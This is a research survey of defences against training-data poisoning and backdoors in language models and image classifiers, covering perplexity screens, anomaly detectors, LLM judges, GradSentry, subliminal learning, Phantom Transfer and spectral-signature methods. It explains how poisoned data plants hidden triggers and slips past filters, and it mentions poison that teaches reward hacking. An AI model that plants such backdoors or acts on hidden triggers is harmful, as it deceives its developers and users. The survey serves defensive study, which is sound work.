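Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out low-perplexity tweets instead might help. A randomly chosen poisoned tweet had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time, so flagging the most fluent tweets would have caught many of the poisoned ones. But the defender would have to know in advance that the poisoned tweets were more fluent, and this filter would miss gibberish.

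They also tried flagging the examples whose answers a model still found hard to predict after two passes through the poisoned training data. This failed for the same reason. In two of the three datasets, practically every poisoned answer was easier to predict than every clean one, so flagging the easiest answers instead would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But this scoring is a population-level method, because each score depends on what the model has learned from the rest of the dataset, including the pattern that the poisoned examples share.

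Wu and colleagues' work also suggests that screening for odd words may add little where developers already rewrite their data. When the researchers had three language models paraphrase the poisoned multiple-choice questions, every rare-token trigger disappeared, but when the trigger was the topic of AI, it survived in more than 99% of the questions.

### Classifiers and caption scores

Developers also screen for quality and for harm. A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text, and a toxicity classifier from examples that people have labelled as harmful. According to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's fine-tuning service has a screen of this type, which rejects a dataset if too many of the examples violate the company's usage policies.

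Such classifiers can catch poison that resembles the bad examples they learned from. An attacker who plants examples of a model complying with harmful requests has to get the harmful answers past the classifier. But the technical notes that Hu and colleagues planted contain nothing harmful. Poor quality is not a reliable sign of poison either, and a filter that scores a whole web page gives little weight to one planted comment at the bottom.

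An example can be poisoned through its label while its text stays the same. Developers often train models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, made models more harmful by swapping the marks on about 212 of 42,537 pairs and adding a trigger to the prompts. They didn't change the responses, and datasets of this kind already contain harmful responses as examples of what to avoid, so a toxicity score cannot be used to distinguish swapped pairs from correct ones. A screen would have to check whether the marked response is the better one, and people often disagree about that.

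For captioned images, the usual screen measures whether the picture and the text match. A model trained on many such pairs turns the image and the caption into representations, and the score is how similar those representations are. The LAION-400M team used this method to discard badly matched pairs. The method needs a trustworthy matching model but no examples of poison. It can catch a stop sign captioned "speed limit", but not the cats in hats from Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment, because the caption "cat" is correct.

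### Anomaly detectors and language-model judges

An anomaly detector learns what is typical of a collection of text and gives a high score to anything that departs from it, so the defender doesn't have to describe the poison. A language-model judge follows written instructions, so the defender can ask it to look for almost anything, but has to state what makes an example unacceptable.

Furukawa and Oprea tested both kinds of screen on the poison they designed to leak other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. Each poisoned example pairs an instruction asking for a question on some topic with a response that gives an ordinary maths problem.

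Furukawa and Oprea used three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a few reference vectors that summarise normal text and scores an example by its distance from them. DATE trains a model on exercises made from the text itself, such as spotting substituted words, and treats text as abnormal if the model does badly on it. SIK converts each text's representation into a sparser code before comparing it with normal text. After removing duplicates, they applied each detector to the instructions, the responses, and the two together. They set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true poison rate.

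The table gives the recall, followed in brackets by the precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

| Screen | Instructions only | Responses only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% (0%) | 38.8% (36.9%) | 14.3% (13.6%) |
| DATE | 40.0% (2.0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SIK | 0% (0%) | 2.0% (2.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 4.1% (1.7%) |

Five of the nine anomaly-detector configurations found no poison. SIK's best result matched the expected result of flagging 2% of the examples at random.

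CVDD did much better than chance on the responses, probably because a response that poses a problem is unusual among thousands that solve one. The percentages correspond to about 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones. Removing them would still leave about 60 poisoned examples, more than the 50 that were enough for the attack to work on one model.

DATE's 40% recall on the instructions probably means that it flagged two distinct poisoned instructions, along with about 100 clean ones. The attack used five topics, with 20 poisoned examples for each, all with the same instruction, so removing duplicates would have left five distinct poisoned instructions. Deleting every copy of the two that DATE flagged would remove 40 of the 100 poisoned examples. But removing duplicates also discarded the most obvious sign of the attack, which was that five requests each appeared 20 times.

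The language-model judge was no better than chance. Its recall of 4.1% and precision of 1.7% imply that it rejected roughly 235 examples, about four of them poisoned. A random selection of that size would have contained four or five.

This failure is surprising because the judge's instructions covered the poison. They listed five requirements: the example had to serve the intended task, include a response that addressed the request, be safe, respect privacy and not try to get around safeguards. The intended task was solving maths or coding problems, and the instructions told the judge to consider the activity in the example, not just whether it contained mathematics. The poisoned examples asked for a new problem and solved nothing, so they failed the first requirement, yet the judge accepted about 96% of them. It had to answer with a single word, so it gave no reasons. The result comes from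 one judge with one set of instructions, and a more capable model, or one allowed to reason before answering, might do better. *Phantom Transfer* also tested language-model judges, on a different kind of poison.

### A screen that caught everything

Zhao and colleagues had much better results with GradSentry, which scores an example by its gradient and not by its text. They calculate the gradient for the model's last layer, the part that converts an internal representation into probabilities for the next token. This gradient is a large grid of numbers. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Zhao and colleagues keep the 16 strongest, divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculate the entropy

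H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. If one direction has 85% of the strength and each of the others has 1%, H is about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to have a higher H than clean ones because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them, which should spread the change over more directions. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does.

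The GradSentry experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Three of the four attacks inserted words or a sentence, and the fourth rewrote the whole input in the style of the Bible. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The attack success rate fell to zero, and the models' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of what it was without a defence.

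Recall was also 100% at every poison rate tested, from 1% to 90%. Two competing methods that sort examples into clusters did badly when more than half the data was poisoned, whereas a per-example score does not depend on which group is the majority.

On entirely clean data, GradSentry removed less than 1% of the examples in three of the datasets but 10.6% in WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. At a false positive rate of 10.6% and a poison rate of 1%, only about one in 12 flagged examples would be poisoned.

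GradSentry is also just partly a per-example method. It scores each example using only that example and a fixed model, but it normally sets the cutoff from the whole dataset, at the gap between a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. If there is no clear gap, it uses a cutoff of 0.7. The best cutoff ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8 depending on the model, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would need to calibrate it.

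All four attacks in these experiments ended the answer with the same invitation to click a malicious link, so a simple search for links might also have found the poison. The link phrase also made the answers longer, which may explain part of the result. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to predict, so a longer answer tends to spread the gradient over more directions. Clean answers in question-answering datasets like these are often only a few words long. If H partly measures length, the method would do worse against poison whose answers are no longer than normal ones. Furukawa and Oprea's examples, in which the response is an ordinary maths problem, would be a harder test.

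### Where screening works well

Screening examples one at a time takes little compute. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, and Zhao and colleagues screened one dataset of 5,000 examples in about two and a half minutes. At the same speed, 100 million examples of similar length would take about 35 days on one processor, or a little over 8 hours on 100 of them. However, Zhao and colleagues have tested GradSentry only on fine-tuning data, and pretraining documents are usually longer. Perplexity scores and small classifiers take even less compute because they do not require gradients.

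A screen with a fixed cutoff can also handle data as it arrives. A company that keeps its users' conversations for training can use one to accept or reject each conversation immediately, but it would have to collect enough conversations before it could run a test that compares them.

Screening can catch a single blatant example, such as a support conversation that directs customers to a fake login page. A population-level test would probably miss one such conversation among a million because it hardly changes any statistic of the dataset, but a harm classifier or a judge might flag it straight away. The defender then knows which example to remove. If the screen also records a reason, a reviewer can check that reason by reading the example, and the contributor can dispute it.

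Screening examples one at a time depends on something being visibly wrong with the individual example. Davies and colleagues argue that defences of this kind are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent fine-tuning attacks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data could pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not want. Anthropic describes the experiment as a deliberately one-sided game, and the screen as one of several defences it uses.

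## Experiments in which harmless-looking examples combine

A set of training examples can teach a model something that no single example contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a language model on statements of the distance between well-known cities and a city identified only by a number. The model could then say that the numbered city was Paris. One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, and it takes about three distances to locate it, so someone who read a single statement would learn very little.

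Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used the same ability in an attack in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned models on 90 answers to personal questions, such as one expressing a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer is harmless and fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler, and the models took on his persona. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that when the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only in response to a trigger.

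A defender who guesses which person the answers describe can check each one against his biography. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried this in *Phantom Transfer* by describing the attack to a language-model judge, which flagged every poisoned example and only 0.07% of the clean ones. A filter that compared word counts with those in a clean version of the dataset also caught every poisoned example, though it may have reacted to formatting tags in the answers rather than to the biography. These examples are hard to pick out only while the defender doesn't know what they have in common. In other experiments, even a defender who knew exactly what the attacker had done could not pick out the poisoned examples.

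### Traits in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments. In one, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student's answers sometimes showed a fondness for cats too, with phrases like "Purrfect!" The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

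Cloud and colleagues proved that, if the teacher and student start from the same base model, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The reason is easiest to see for squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. A training step of size η changes the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its product with Δ:

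Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, whatever the input. Each list of numbers moves the student only slightly, but none moves it the other way, so the effect builds up over thousands of lists.

Averaging over many examples can bring out such a signal for a defender too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on 512 subliminal examples with its activity on 512 control examples, and also averages the gradients. The average gradients correlated clearly with the direction the researchers had used to plant the trait, but they doubt they would have found or understood the signal without already knowing that direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a related task, predicting from a whole training set whether a model will pick up an unintended behaviour, but leaves identifying the responsible examples to later work.

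Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover the trait without knowing what it is. Their method needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how its parameters change. A coding dataset and a dialogue dataset teach different skills, but the teacher's trait should contribute about equally to both changes. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

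û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

When the directions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait contributes an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and some skill contributes an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 5. The average change points mostly towards the skill. After the division, the trait has a weight of 1/0.1² = 100 and the skill has a weight of 5/5² = 0.2, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. The defender can then exaggerate this direction in a model and see which new topics appear in its output.

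In tests with animal preferences on seven new tasks, the method recovered the traits, and removing the estimated direction suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. Egan and colleagues note that the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It also needs several varied datasets from the suspect teacher, so it is better suited to vetting a source than to searching a mixed corpus.

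No single audit seems to cover every kind of transfer. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, measured how closely a student model's first update on the data matched the change that fine-tuning had made to the teacher. In one controlled setting, this measure predicted almost perfectly whether the teacher's trait would transfer to the student. But in two model families, four audits failed to detect a tendency to flatter the user that depended on a condition in the prompt. Madl warns that an audit can give false assurance when a trait transfers by a route the audit was not designed to check.

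### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe poison that has little or no effect until someone adds clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it extend number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers between 1 and 999 and contained none of 13 numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 88. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name.

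After fine-tuning on 5,000 of Michael's lists, the original model never answered in German. After fine-tuning on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that had another name or no name. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. Adding poisoned lists instead of clean ones was much less effective, as 100,000 poisoned lists alone gave a rate of at most 4%. With another small model, Gemma-3-4b, adding clean data raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

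Clarke and colleagues also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate. The share of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the peak was lower and came at a poison rate of 35%, so its exact height and position are uncertain.

They propose that the model links German mainly to the number task and not to the name Michael. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model could link German to either, but the task is a much larger part of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for it.

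They express this as a regression with two features, the task and the trigger. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. It works like *a* imaginary examples that have the task but not the trait, and *c* imaginary examples that have the trigger but not the trait. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

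q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. For a training set of fixed size, the formula gives a peak at a poison rate of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when q = 1. A peak at 30% would correspond to q of about 0.18.

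Several results fit this account. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and in all nine settings in which they removed the names from the prompts. Other results do not fit. According to the formula, poisoned examples alone should never be enough, but Gemma-3-4b learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

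### The effect in other models and data

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image classifier. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in one corner and the label 7. The training set also had correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training with 500 poisoned digits, the network misclassified 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the square as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while the network misclassified at most 0.3% of digits without the square as 7. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

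Anyone can see that a 3 labelled 7 is wrong, so this poison does not look harmless. Before the clean data was added, the network also misclassified 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7s even without the square. Adding the clean data corrected this fault, which made the network look better on ordinary test images, but it also extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

In a third experiment, the poisoned answers were outdated bird names from an 1838 book. With 600 of them, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael read as if from the 19th century. With 20,000 clean bird names added, the share was 71.9%. These rates are probably too high, because a language model did the scoring. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the scoring model had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

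The effect was smaller in a more worrying case, where the poisoned examples were answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, under a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for this behaviour. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they were mixed with clean data and made up only 20% of the training set, the figure was 15.7%. The researchers found no such effect with a dataset of risky financial advice, because that poison already made the model misaligned without clean data.

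The subliminal experiments mostly used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning more efficient by training small added matrices instead of the original parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on this method. But Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in all nine runs in which they trained every parameter of Gemma-3-4b, although it later disappeared in six of them. They have not tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

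### Looking for the trigger

A developer might check a new dataset by training a small model on it and testing its behavior. Michael's 5,000 lists would pass this check, because the backdoor would appear only after the developer mixed them with other number lists. The developer would have to run the check on the mixture that will train the final model.

The model trained only on poison does shift slightly towards German internally. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved the model's representation of each prompt towards German, as a percentage of the shift produced by an explicit instruction to answer in German. For prompts that mentioned Michael, the shift was about 14% after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, though none of the answers was in German. It was about 82% after training on 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. A defender could measure this shift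 before any German appeared, but would have to think of testing for German.

The trigger is also a regularity in the dataset, since every poisoned prompt contains the name Michael and no clean prompt does. Counting names might not be enough to detect it, however. Half of the 100,000 clean prompts have no name, and the other half are divided among ten names, so each appears about 5,000 times, as often as Michael. In the smaller training set with 30% poison, Michael would appear 9,000 times and each other name only about 1,050 times, a difference that would be easy to see.

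A better test would compare the lists written for Michael with those written for everyone else. The lists must differ somehow, since the model learns German from the difference, and the other ten names provide a clean comparison within the suspect dataset. A defender could train a classifier to guess the name from the list and see whether it does unusually well on Michael's. Clarke and colleagues did not try this, and the difference may be too subtle for an ordinary classifier. The defender would also have to think of dividing the data by name. If the trigger were a theme or a turn of phrase, there would be many more ways to divide the data.

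Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as a unique template, before mixing data from several sources. Their experiments without names suggest that this could work, but they leave testing it to later research.

### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning largely fails when the teacher and student have different base models, which limits its use to an attacker. Draganov and colleagues overcame this by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They took the prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and had a teacher model answer them as briefly as possible. They also gave the teacher a hidden instruction to love a target and to let this show in its answers. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

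To remove answers that revealed the target, the researchers first discarded any that matched a long list of related words. A language-model judge that had been told about the attack then scored each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers discarded any answer with a score above zero. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, the teacher explained what an API is with "A software intermediary."

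The experiments used two teachers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and four students, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each student answered 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite religion", and success was measured by how often it named the target. Across all 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

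The strength of the effect is hard to predict. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Stalin as the target, success rates were at most 2%, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the persona. In a larger trial with 30 public figures as targets, the largest student model's success rate rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso. It rose by at least 10 points for only 11 of the 30.

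### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences, including a control that removed a random 10% of the data. Two word-frequency filters flag examples with words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic version uses the original Alpaca answers, and the informed version uses clean answers from the same teacher. Two language-model judges read every example. The basic judge first reads 1,000 examples and looks for suspicious themes, whereas the informed judge receives a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence has a language model paraphrase every answer.

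Four more defences look for clusters or outliers in a general-purpose text encoder's representations of the examples. The last defence is a classifier that the researchers trained on clean data and on labelled poison from all four targets.

On the datasets that Gemma-3 wrote, the word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples. The basic filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it did little better than chance. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean data. The informed judge did best on the UK dataset, where it flagged 5.8% of the poisoned examples. One answer it removed there was "Tea. Rain.", in reply to a request for two liquids.

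The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data each defence did not remove. Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so differences of about 10 points may be due to chance.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
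| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

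The classifier was the only defence that stopped an attack completely, and it did so only for Stalin. Paraphrasing was the most effective of the other defences, leaving an average success rate of 36% across the four students and four targets, compared with 56% for random removal. A paraphrase changes the wording of an answer but usually keeps its content, so part of the signal is probably in what the teacher's answers mention. This would also explain why the attack works better with open-ended prompts, which allow a wider range of content. With 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with 5,000 answers to moderately open prompts.

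### What the failed defences can tell a defender

The informed judge's recall is low partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with a similar description of the attack, to discard every answer in which it detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining poison therefore consisted of examples that the model had not flagged. A real attacker could do the same with a publicly available judge, but might not know which judge the defender will use.

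The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, whereas clustering and spectral methods look for a poisoned minority that stands out from a clean majority. Their failure here is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a mixed dataset. Draganov and colleagues built one mixed dataset of 50,000 examples, half of them clean, for a backdoor that makes a model favour Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this backdoor, but the researchers do not report tests of the clustering methods on it.

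Deleting examples is a poor defence against an entirely poisoned dataset because the remaining examples are poisoned too. A filter with 90% recall would leave about 5,000 of 52,000 examples, which can be enough to poison a model. In the UK test, the classifier left only 4,266 examples, yet GPT-4.1 Mini still named the UK 36% of the time, the same rate as after random removal. The defender needs to decide whether to trust the source, which requires judging the dataset as a whole.

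The classifier might easily tell the datasets apart as wholes, even though it is usually wrong about any one example. It sorted examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Draganov and colleagues give its accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another. They used it only to filter examples, but the lower figure allows a rough calculation for whole datasets. Out of 1,000 examples, divided evenly among the classes, the classifier would get about 300 right. Guessing would get about 200 right, with a standard deviation of 13, so the excess is about 8 standard deviations. With 260 examples, it would still be about 4.

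This isn't a practical defence. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples of the attack and from a clean twin of the poisoned data, in which the same teacher answered the same kinds of prompts. A defender who receives a dataset from a stranger has neither. Without the twin, a harmless change of teacher or writing style might produce just as large an excess. The calculation also doesn't show that every target is equally detectable. The classifier recognised the Stalin data much better than the Catholicism data, which may be why it stopped only the Stalin attack.

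The informed word-frequency filter had a matching clean dataset for comparison, but it only flagged examples containing particular unusual words. Adding up small differences across the whole vocabulary would have been a fairer test of whether the two datasets differ.

### Questioning the trained model

Another way to pool the evidence is to train a model on the data and then examine the model. Training turns thousands of faint preferences in the data into one strong preference, which is easier to notice. Draganov and colleagues trained four student models on the pro-Reagan data, asked them questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of all four students, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model.

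GPT-5 was less successful at working out what was wrong. It recognised the problem as a planted sentiment in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the student model, and mentioned Reagan in its explanations in at most 40%. The poisoned models also scored close to the clean one on Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another and a judge reads the conversation.

The backdoored models were harder to catch because ordinary questions don't activate the backdoor. Under direct questioning, GPT-5 found something wrong with the four models in 0%, 10%, 20% and 80% of evaluations, compared with 10% for the clean model, and it never identified the backdoor. So a trigger protects the attacker from audits after training, but it also adds a pattern to the data, as with Michael's name.

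### Poison count and poison rate

Results differ on whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean data surrounds them. In Phantom Transfer, the share mattered, because a training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Subliminal learning without a trigger seems even more sensitive to clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer.

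In their own German experiment, the numbers of poisoned and clean lists both mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while the backdoor's highest success rate in each run averaged 21% with 500 poisoned lists and 78% with 1,500. Given enough poisoned lists, adding clean ones strengthened the backdoor, but only to a limit that depended on the batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. A developer could therefore weaken such an attack by using smaller batches, but not reliably, because with 1,500 poisoned lists the backdoor still worked when there was only one for every two batches.

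Differences in what models learn from the clean data could explain much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean documents never contain the trigger, so they give the model no reason to unlearn its response to the trigger. The main version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger, so clean and poisoned answers to similar prompts train the model toward opposite behaviors, and the larger share tends to have the stronger effect. In the German experiment, the model learns from the clean lists that number lists don't go with German, which strengthens the link with Michael. This explanation does not cover a backdoor in human preference data, also cited by Clarke and colleagues, that had a trigger but failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

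Whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset affects how well a defender can detect it by pooling weak scores. The sum of the scores stands out by z = ms/√N, so an attack that needs a fixed number m becomes harder to detect as the dataset size N grows. If the attack instead needs a fixed share p, then m = pN and z = ps√N, so it becomes easier to detect as N grows. Phantom Transfer appears to need a fixed share, so a larger dataset should make it easier to detect, provided that the defender can find a score on which its examples differ from clean ones.

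## Experiments that look for clusters in a model's representations

Poisoned examples that look unrelated in the data can have similar representations in a model trained on that data. Several defences therefore search the model's representations for a group of examples that lies apart from the rest. Researchers developed most of these defences for image classifiers, where every image has one label from a fixed set of classes.

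### Why poisoned examples group together

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on some photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. A model trained on these data learns to predict "speed limit" from the numbers and shape of genuine speed-limit signs, and from the sticker on the poisoned ones. Because the sticker is a reliable clue, training strengthens the part of the representation that responds to it. The representations of the poisoned images then move away from those of the genuine ones, all in roughly the same direction.

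In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly a trigger can dominate a model's predictions. They poisoned 0.5% of GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, using images from a single class. The trigger then worked on 55% of images from all classes. When they pasted it onto random images that belonged to no class, the model gave the attacker's label 98.7% of the time.

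The grouping is much weaker before training. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried their detection method on raw pixels and found the signal too faint, because ordinary photographs differ from one another far more than a small mark changes any one of them.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first methods to use this grouping. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, passes every training example through it and records the output of the last hidden layer. The defender then sorts these representations by label, compresses each to a few numbers and splits every class in two with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

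K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split means anything. The simplest check is size. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 10% poison split into clusters of about 10% and 90%. Another check is the silhouette score, which averages

(b − a) / max(a, b)

over all points, where a is a point's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of two real groups. The most expensive check is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If most of the supposed speed limits come out as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the defender has also found the true label.

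The method was tested on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. K-means put the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. Subtler triggers are harder to detect this way, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

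### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method gives every example a score instead of splitting the class in two. For each class, the defender calculates the average representation R̄ and subtracts it from the representation R(xᵢ) of every example. The top singular vector v of the resulting table is the direction in which the class varies most. The score of example i is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

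τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender takes the largest number of poisoned examples expected, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the model. This method applies the variance test from robust statistics to the model's learned representations.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in each of its 10 classes. The triggers were small marks, and the attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In one case, poisoned car images labelled as cats raised the largest singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. In 9 of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 out of 250, but after retraining the trigger worked on only 2% of test images, compared with 74% before. That backdoor was also initially the weakest of the 16, and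 a trigger the model has learned less well probably has a weaker effect on its representations.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the poisoned and clean averages, μ_p and μ_c, are far enough apart:

‖μ_p − μ_c‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here ε is the share of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The groups' averages must be about 8σ apart when 10% of a class is poisoned, 24σ apart at 1%, and 77σ apart at 0.1%. Smaller separations may be enough in practice, but the formula shows why rare poison is hard to detect.

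The mislabelled images in these tests were also easy to detect because the model has to represent a car labelled as a cat differently from a cat. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) kept the labels correct and made poisoned images that the model represents much like clean ones. In a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral signatures method flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned.

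### Removing ordinary variation first

The direction in which a class varies most may have nothing to do with poison. Suppose the representations of clean images have a variance of 100 in one direction, because of differences in lighting, and a variance of 1 in a second direction. If 1% of the images are poisoned and lie 5 units from the clean mean in the second direction, they raise its variance from 1 to only about 1.25. The top singular vector still points in the lighting direction, in which the poisoned images look ordinary.

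SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) deals with this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The poison's direction then has the largest variance, at 1.25. The defender ranks examples by a score that combines the directions with the most remaining variance. The rescaling has to use a robust estimate, one that a small group of outliers cannot shift much. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, ordinary whitening would also shrink the poison's variance to 1, and no direction would stand out.

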